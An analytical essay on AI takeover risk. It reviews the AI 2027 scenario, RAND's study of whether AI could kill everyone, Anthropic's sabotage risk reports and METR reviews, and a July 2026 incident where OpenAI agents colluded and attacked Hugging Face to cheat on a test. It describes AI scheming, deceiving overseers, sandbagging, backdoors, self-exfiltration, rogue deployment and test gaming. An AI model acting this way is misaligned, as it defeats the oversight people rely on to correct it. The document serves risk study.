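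The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company.

By now OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February. The committee has to decide whether to pause. People who want to continue argue that the evidence might mean nothing and that a pause would give China the lead, and perhaps control of the future.

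The race also gives OpenBrain a reason to continue whether its lead is small or large. In October, OpenBrain can't stop because DeepCent is too close. A month later, DeepCent has fallen further behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" This explains a failed response better than the Sable story does, because nobody has to be oblivious, only more afraid of China than of Agent-4.

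There is some evidence that real companies are more cautious. Parekh (2026) says in a September newsletter post, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July. That is encouraging, but a short pause is easier for a company than giving up the system that does most of its research. Parekh's main point is that governments have mostly responded to AI incidents by debating, drafting and waiting, which is less comforting.

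### Two votes apart

The story splits into two endings at the committee's vote. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing their votes would change the outcome.

In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the contradictions in their answers show that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AI models work. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research by only 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4 by that point, and it is still misaligned. But people can read its reasoning, so they can see how each change in training affects its goals, and its successor is aligned.

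Even this ending depends a good deal on luck. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only about four months later than in the other ending. AIs write most of the safety tests it has to pass, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up in control of it. The team prefers this choice to racing but does not recommend the ending as a plan. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the team's proposal for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Larsen thinks the slowdown should stretch development over "maybe a decade or so".

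### The handover

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, people give the AI nearly everything it needs:

- **November 2027.** Agent-4 finishes Agent-5, and OpenBrain puts it to work inside the company. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees evidence that it is trustworthy and never sees evidence that it isn't. The committee gives it more independence.
- **December 2027.** Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders start to rely on its advice. The team thinks this is probably the last month in which people could still have kept control.
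- **2028.** OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and officials accept almost everything it recommends. It tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the matching argument in Beijing. Both countries let AI run their weapons programmes and set up special zones where it directs the building of factories.
- **2029.** The two AIs negotiate a peace treaty, under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. People celebrate, but the successor serves the two AIs' goals and neither country's.
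- **Early 2030.** The successor asks for permission to build on land where people live, and gets it.

In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone, more than two years after people last had much chance of taking back control from the AIs.

The handover resembles the gradual loss of human influence that other writers expect even without a takeover, but here an AI directs it. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, and says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the committee, whose members had already decided that things were probably fine. The treaty is harder to believe, because it requires two heavily armed rivals to trust their survival to a machine designed by AIs that some of their own experts had warned them about.

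### What the story needs

The speed-up from automated research comes first, since without it Agent-4 doesn't exist in 2027. Three other assumptions matter nearly as much.

One assumption is that Agent-4 can pass on its goals. OpenBrain tried to give Agent-4 the goals in the Spec, with Agent-3's help, and failed. Agent-4 starts out knowing no more than people do about how to give an AI chosen goals, but it succeeds within about two months. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and it simplifies the problem by giving Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. So the story depends on alignment being too hard for OpenBrain and Agent-3 but fairly quick work for the next model. That could be true, but only if the difficulty of alignment falls within a narrow range.

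Agent-4 also benefits because nobody can read its thoughts. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic".

*AI 2027* also assumes that one American company clearly leads the race, with China close behind. The real race among American companies has been tighter. A later variant by other writers, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it. A closer race puts the first company to pause at a greater disadvantage. It also means that no single committee can stop the danger, since a rival may have its own Agent-4.

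The last is fast construction. By the end of 2028, the special zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy could double in about a year even without outside trade. Today's world economy takes about twenty years to double. The team cites the conversion of factories during the Second World War, and car factories, which produce their own weight in cars in less than a year. The car comparison is weaker than it sounds, because cars are much simpler to make than the machines that make them. But if construction took ten years instead of two, the AI would just need people for longer. It would already have the authority, and the team describes it as willing to wait.

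### The record so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, found that the things it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, and the real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace, though the organisation admits that some were easy. The clearest miss was OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals, since the real leader was at most two months ahead.

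At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team estimated that this would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their forecasts moved later throughout 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again.

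The largest change came on 10 November. The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had caused a 1.7x speed-up, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. This figure covers all AI progress, so it isn't directly comparable with the multipliers for algorithms alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

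All of them now think AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

That is a big change to base mainly on one estimate of one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3x to 3x, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote the post in a hurry. But their simpler methods, which extrapolate different trends, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the 1.7x estimate.

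Outsiders have judged the scenario more favorably than they expected to. Forecasters at FutureSearch worked on the original timelines, so they aren't fully independent, but they had argued for later dates. At the time, they thought the story was far-fetched because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. A year later, they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close to our reality". In the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed the scenario, a reply that seems to come from one of the graders defends the scenario's weakest score, which was for how much AI speeds up research. The score is low mostly because of a lower estimate of where AI had started from, and less because of how fast it was improving.

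All of this evidence concerns the first half of the story. The team forecast events up to the end of 2026 largely by extending existing trends, and says the rest is much more speculative. A good record on revenue and coding makes the dates more believable, but it provides very little evidence about whether an Agent-4 would scheme, or how a committee would vote if it did.

### The slow world outside

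The main objection to the scenario is that, although AI may improve very quickly, people and organisations set the pace at which it changes society, and they change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

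One reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for society, because OpenBrain both develops the AI and uses it. It can have Agent-2 help build Agent-3 without a regulator's approval or any change to hospital procedures, and the public doesn't see either model while the important work is going on. OpenBrain is limited mainly by computing power, which the AI 2027 team's multipliers already take into account.

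That reply works only if AI can do the research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where it has improved rapidly, and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to keep getting better at the missing skill, judging which experiments are worth running, until it surpasses the best human researchers. The two groups, whose posts came out on the same day, disagree most clearly on this point. More tests could settle the question fairly soon, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with better models.

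The objection is much stronger against the scenario's account of the years after 2027, when armies, ministries and factories in two countries reorganise around an AI within months. Governments can waive rules in special zones, but they can't as easily shorten the time it takes to train workers, secure supplies or win over suspicious generals. If those steps took a decade, people would have far longer to notice that something was wrong.

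But slow institutions are also slow to supervise. In the story, Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment. OpenBrain counts only a release to outsiders as deployment, so the British government doesn't know what Agent-3 can do while the model is transforming the company's research.

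## RAND's test: could AI kill everyone?

Sable and the AIs in AI 2027 have little trouble killing people once they have enough power. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, asked whether it would be that easy. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon supposed that an AI wanted everyone dead and examined what would stand in its way.

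### A hypothesis to knock down

Vermeer proposed the project and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started out sceptical. Forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such numbers help anyone reduce the risk. Their hypothesis was instead that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it.

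RAND's researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone. They set aside whether it would try, which let them avoid the argument about what goals AI systems will have. The AI succeeded only if every human being died, so a collapse of civilisation that left a few thousand survivors counted as a failure.

A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but rejecting any number of scenarios would not confirm it, since somebody might always think of another. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that might work does not refute it unless someone can show that it would work. The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, which people commonly see as existential risks.

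### Nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer argues that some people would probably survive even if an AI managed to launch them all. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The comparison with the meteor is not very reassuring, because humans might not survive a somewhat smaller disaster either. A better argument is that people live almost everywhere and can adapt, so to kill everyone, a war would have to make every inhabited region unliveable.

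The team also considered how an AI might cause a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists three routes. A government might deliberately make AI part of its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people with authority to launch, by misleading them about an enemy or feeding them false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons systems.

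RAND's researchers concluded that "at present" an AI couldn't cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. According to ABC News, they warned that this could change if governments bring AI into the decision chain or if an AI gains unauthorised access. Governments could choose to make the first change at any time. Safeguards that keep outsiders away from the weapons may also be less effective if an AI deceives someone with the authority to use them.

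RAND has two reasons for thinking AI won't cause extinction through nuclear war, and only one depends on safeguards. If the safeguards failed, the resulting war could be the worst disaster in history and still not cause extinction.

Some experts are less confident that anyone would survive. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* identified 17 threats to global health. According to Cribb's *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (2026), it concluded that two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity before 2100. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of both remains low. The commission's conclusion conflicts with RAND's view of nuclear war, but it isn't evidence about misaligned AI, because in malicious use, people direct the harm.

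### Engineered pathogens

The team took pandemics more seriously. But as Vermeer explains in Scientific American, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to eventually restart the species. Even a disease that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000.

Survival would be a little harder than these totals make it look. If the 800,000 survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have about a hundred left, and they would have to feed themselves and find other survivors. But Vermeer relies less on lucky individuals than on communities that would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

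For that reason, the main obstacle is isolated communities rather than lethality. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could cause a rapid global outbreak. But the AI would then have to reach those communities or kill them some other way. RAND's researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

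Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. This is only just consistent with the hypothesis that AI has no conclusive way to kill everyone, and it is considerably more worrying than the hypothesis alone.

ABC News points out that in RAND's pathogen scenario, humans oversee and carry out the attack. The scenario is therefore more useful for judging whether such an attack could work than how a misaligned AI would carry one out. An AI acting for itself would need human helpers or robots capable enough to replace them.

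### Heating the planet on purpose

Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone even if an AI sped it up, because people could move to cooler places, including the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide. Industry can produce them in bulk, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer calculates that less of these gases, by weight, than the plastic people make each year could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

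The team came closest to refuting its own hypothesis when it considered deliberate heating of the planet, which the study called "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted by The Sociable. Isolation, which can protect a community from disease, wouldn't help if the whole planet were too hot.

The team was much less sure what AI would add, calling it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing this. An AI would have to organise enormous chemical production and hide both the work and its purpose from international monitors. Governments would still be functioning during production, unlike in the pathogen scenario, where the AI's hardest task comes after most people have died. People would therefore have a chance to notice and shut the factories down.

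### What the AI would need

From the three cases, RAND's researchers drew up four requirements for an AI to cause extinction:

1. It has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the machinery that would do the killing, for example missile launch systems or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
4. It can survive and operate without human maintainers.

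Vermeer says an AI missing any of the four would fail, but thinks someone could plausibly build one that has them all, perhaps without meaning to, since developers are already making AI more autonomous and have seen it scheme and deceive.

The first requirement doesn't fit the usual argument about misaligned AI very well. In the paperclip story, the machine removes people partly because they might switch it off. An AI with that motive needs people to be unable to stop it. A few thousand survivors in remote places probably couldn't, so it would have little reason to hunt them down. RAND's researchers conclude that none of their three scenarios could cause extinction by accident, which seems right. But their conclusion doesn't cover an AI whose factories and power plants eventually make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, as Sable's would.

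The second requirement may become easier to meet as robots spread. In a separate paper on robotics and frontier AI, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away" from becoming AI-enabled adversaries. It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. A robot that an AI took over might also be unable to do the work the AI needed, because a machine built to move boxes can't necessarily run a chemical plant.

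### Who keeps the power on?

The fourth requirement limits present AI the most. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. People operate the power stations, maintain the grid and make the spare parts, so an attack that killed enough of them would also disable the AI. The Sociable reports that, in the pathogen scenario, RAND's researchers expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

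RAND's researchers expect some communities to survive the first attack, so the AI would need to keep acting after society had begun to collapse in order to cause extinction. It would have to search the planet for survivors while losing the power, networks and machines it needed for the search.

An AI might persuade some people to help it, but it couldn't kill everyone while it still depended on them. It would first need robots that could do their work and repair and replace one another. Those robots would require mines, factories and transport as well as advanced software.

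None of this rules out extinction, but it means the AI would need a largely automated economy before it killed the last people. Until then, an AI that wants to keep operating has a strong reason to keep many people alive. Both of the earlier stories follow this order. Sable keeps enough people alive to run its infrastructure until robots can replace them, and the AIs in AI 2027 build a robot economy first.

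That is some protection, but only against extinction. An AI that misjudged how much it depended on people, or did not care whether it survived, might still kill a large share of humanity before its own power failed.

### How strict is the test?

An AI that killed 99.99% of humanity, or about eight billion people, would not meet RAND's standard. Many people who worry about AI use a broader one. Axios notes that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation.

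An earlier RAND assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024), used a broader standard, treating global catastrophe separately from extinction. It examined six threats, including AI, asteroids, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

Extinction is a narrow standard but an unambiguous one, whereas people can disagree about whether a damaged civilisation would recover. The team could also check claims of extinction against numbers of warheads and survivors. But a reader may take "AI probably couldn't kill everyone" to mean "AI probably couldn't cause a global disaster", which the study doesn't show.

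Looking at one method at a time may underestimate even the risk of extinction. The researchers acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. They also warn that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild the population. A few thousand people could in principle rebuild it, but only if nothing else went badly wrong for a long time.

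### Control without mass killing

The main published criticism came a month later from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the team was wrong to start by asking how an AI could kill everyone, because conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want and instead show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless.

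The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, then surrendered. By this calculation, killing about 0.01% of the population was enough to cause a loss of control. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction later by any method and over any period.

The bombing supports the point that taking power can require far fewer deaths than extinction does, but the 0.01% figure should not be taken as an estimate of how many people an AI would have to kill. The bombing worked as a threat because a German army had already invaded and could continue the war. An AI would need some comparable way to enforce its demands, and the Observatory suggests only in general terms how it would get one, such as by manipulating public opinion or stealing money to hire people.

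It also makes the maintenance problem less urgent, because an AI that ruled people could keep them working until it no longer needed them. The AI would still have to meet RAND's fourth requirement before the last people died, but it would have no deadline.

RAND does not appear to have replied. A commenter on the post defended the study, saying the Observatory had unfairly changed the criteria, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques capable of causing extinction. The commenter also doubted that loss of control would make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Someone defending the Observatory's position answered that whoever controls a population can make part of it kill the rest, even with simple technology, as past genocides have shown.

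The defence is fair in that the researchers answered the question they set themselves, but their study largely leaves out extinction that follows a takeover. One of them, Moon, has since studied a harm that involves no attack. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a model by Moon and a colleague, Benjamin Boudreaux, of how AI could gradually erode people's ability to make their own decisions.

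The Observatory's other complaint is that the study considers only known methods and gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to them. As in the chess argument, three researchers can't predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. Commenters asked the Observatory for a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. This was a reasonable request, because researchers can't test a method that nobody can describe. RAND's results are useful evidence about the three methods it examined, but they can't rule out others.

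The two sides also disagree about what to do. Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down, arguing in Scientific American that people care deeply about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Vermeer instead proposes reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see", which is unfair given these proposals. Most of them would make the world safer even if no AI turned against people, but only the safety research would do much about an AI that took control without using any of the three means.

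## The pathways AI developers assess in their own models

RAND started with three ways to kill people and asked whether an AI could use them. AI companies' risk reports start instead with the damage an AI agent could do in its current role, because agents already write much of the companies' code and do some of their research.

Anthropic was the first leading company to publish such an assessment of misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could defeat humanity by numbers alone, co-wrote the report. Bowman recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the work took six months and involved hundreds of people.

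The pilot's subject was sabotage, meaning "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, quotes this definition in its review of the pilot. Because the catastrophe can come later, a model can commit sabotage just by leaving people more exposed than before, perhaps to a different AI, even if it doesn't kill anyone or seize anything itself.

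### Eight ways to do lasting damage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers eight pathways:

1. Diffuse sandbagging: the model quietly does less than its best across a wide range of safety research. Safety methods fall behind, and the company later builds a more dangerous model that it can't control.
2. Targeted undermining of safety research: the model spoils particular projects, such as a test for deception. People then trust a dangerous system because it passed.
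3. Code backdoors: the model hides weaknesses in software for a future misaligned model to use. That model starts out with access that nobody meant to give it.
4. Poisoned training data: the model tampers with the data that will train its successors, so they inherit goals that nobody chose.
5. Self-exfiltration: the model copies itself to outside computers, where its developer can no longer switch it off and it can gather resources unsupervised.
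6. Rogue internal deployment: agents run on the company's own computers without anyone's knowledge. They have powerful chips to work with and may be able to interfere with the next model.
7. Undermining other AI developers: the model does similar damage at another large AI company, so one company's caution no longer protects everyone.
8. Undermining government decisions: the model distorts the work of officials who rely on it. A major government might then misjudge a crisis or fail to act on a dangerous AI.

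Most of these pathways also appear in the fictional scenarios, but Anthropic does not describe how they would end. Agent-4 deliberately does poor safety research and designs a successor loyal to itself, Sable runs a stolen copy of itself, and Agent-5 misleads governments.

That gap is smaller than it seems, because a company can look for spoiled experiments even though it can't test whether one would lead to mass death ten years later. Without that first step, the rest of the pathway can't happen. But the list can still miss a first step that nobody has thought of. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is "sufficient", but the main support for this is that its staff tried hard to think of other pathways.

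(The pilot had a ninth pathway, in which the model leaks secrets to damage Anthropic. The company counted this as a danger to the world because it believes its own work makes catastrophe less likely. The later lists leave it out.)

### How the argument works

Anthropic separates misalignment that people have already seen, such as a model breaking rules to finish a task, from misalignment that might be hidden. Hidden misalignment could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour almost everywhere, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. For each kind, Anthropic treats the expected harm as the product of how likely the model is to have that misalignment, how much harm it would do if nobody intervened, and how likely people are to fail to stop it.

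| Kind of misalignment | Chance that the model has it | Harm if nobody intervened | Chance that people fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Hidden and pervasive | Very low | Severe by definition | Somewhat low |
| Hidden and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Combined with the chance | Low |

Sable and Agent-4 belong in the middle row. Anthropic is only mildly confident that it could stop such a model, so its argument rests mostly on not having built one. Its evidence is that earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind, and that its alignment tests would probably have revealed it. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was also easy to see. (The company became less sure of this last point after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform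 Hugging Face in July.)

All this evidence depends on the August report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on them. Finding no misalignment is good evidence that there is none if a model can't hide it, but means very little if it can. Anthropic acknowledges this, and the first limitation it lists is that its models may be better at hiding than it believes.

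Anthropic also argues that people would stop a misaligned model. If people could undo the damage, the company expects the model to try to cause it more than once. Many of those attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, someone would notice at least one, and the company would fix the problem.

This works better for repeated behaviour than for a single act. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) said its evidence gave strong reassurance about plans that need long, reliable and hidden effort, but less about "one-off actions". Self-exfiltration is the clearest worry, because a model might need to succeed only once. Anthropic assesses irreversible threats like this separately and still thinks people would probably prevent the catastrophe.

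### From "very low" to "low"

In a pilot assessment in October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Evan Hubinger, one of the pilot's two internal reviewers, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The two views are compatible because the pilot's rating covers only existing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed no significant risk of this kind. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but no such record exists for a model that only the company's own staff are using, and several of the pathways begin during internal use.

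On 1 September, Anthropic wrote that it now considered the risk "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate British government test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

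For the risk rating, the time it took to find one of these cases may matter more than the break-ins themselves. It happened in January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The rating depends on someone noticing when a model misbehaves, and in this case nobody did for about seven months. (These were tests built by an outside partner, so they say less about how well Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude.)

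Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again rated the risk as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating. But he calls such judgements "a function of vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees the numbers rise a little with each model, and then decides whether they have risen enough to matter. The complaint is fair, since an outsider can't tell what result would have led to a higher rating.

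### What other companies look for

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have defined the danger more by what a model can do. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation well enough, and can be stealthy enough, that without extra precautions nobody could rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. The level applies whether or not the model is inclined to do so.

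The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides the same danger among several categories. AI self-improvement is a "tracked" category, with thresholds at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place. Sandbagging, undermining safeguards and self-replication are "research" categories, which OpenAI was studying but had not yet set thresholds for.

Defining the danger by capability avoids the difficult question of what a model's goals are. But once a model is capable enough, the definition does little to help the company decide which misbehaviour to look for, and Anthropic's list is more useful for that.

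METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR concentrated on rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible. It concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

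80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* examines the evidence in terms of motive, opportunity and means. For one part of METR's study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining how a malicious Claude might start a rogue deployment without being caught. METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents' actions included breaking out of test environments, faking results and trying to hide what they had done.

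At about the time it was gathering this evidence, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The two conclusions are consistent because starting a minimal rogue deployment is only the first step in the sixth pathway. The agents would still have to stay hidden, or survive people's attempts to remove them, and then do something catastrophic. An agent's motive could also be as modest as taking extra computing power to finish its task, which would be an example of Barak's bounded misalignment.

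It would help to know which motive caused the behaviour. METR wants independent researchers to investigate questions about the worst incidents, such as whether copies of a model colluded and whether its training had rewarded the behaviour. The researchers could rerun the models in similar situations, or remove parts of the training data to see what changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

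### Models that suspect a test

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's AI testing body. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three kinds of oversight: audits before a company releases a model, monitoring while people use it, and investigations after something goes wrong. An audit is less informative if the model detects that it is being audited.

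Models have become better at recognising when they are being evaluated as their general abilities have grown. Anthropic found in its investigations that Mythos 5.2 was more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models, cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety.

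An investigator measures the problem by examining the model's internal activity for signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so nobody knows how far to discount the good results.

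Suspecting a test isn't misbehaviour. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may mention the suspicion and should still act as if the consequences may be real. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can produce the same transcript as one that always behaves well. This weakens the argument that a model has no hidden misalignment, because that argument relies on alignment tests to reveal it.

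Anthropic found that Claude made the opposite mistake in the four break-ins, discounting evidence that the systems around it were real. This can be dangerous even without scheming, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic writes the risk reports and chooses the ratings for models it sells. In the August report, Claude reviews the risk assessment, but it is hardly an independent reviewer. METR has reviewed several of the reports, sometimes with little access. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

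On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also said it would work with METR on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved, according to The Decoder.

Closer access has already led to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. Anthropic separately assesses the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control or power shifts abruptly between countries. One sign it looks for is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 said Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*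 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public can read METR's conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. Outsiders still have to trust someone's account of the missing passages, but that account now comes from an organisation that doesn't sell the model.

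## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents working together against people's wishes began as a routine test at OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

Two accounts appeared in late August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident, including the company's own security failures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

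### An impossible test

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness isn't serious enough to allow an attack. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%.

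OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for another way to pass, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved.

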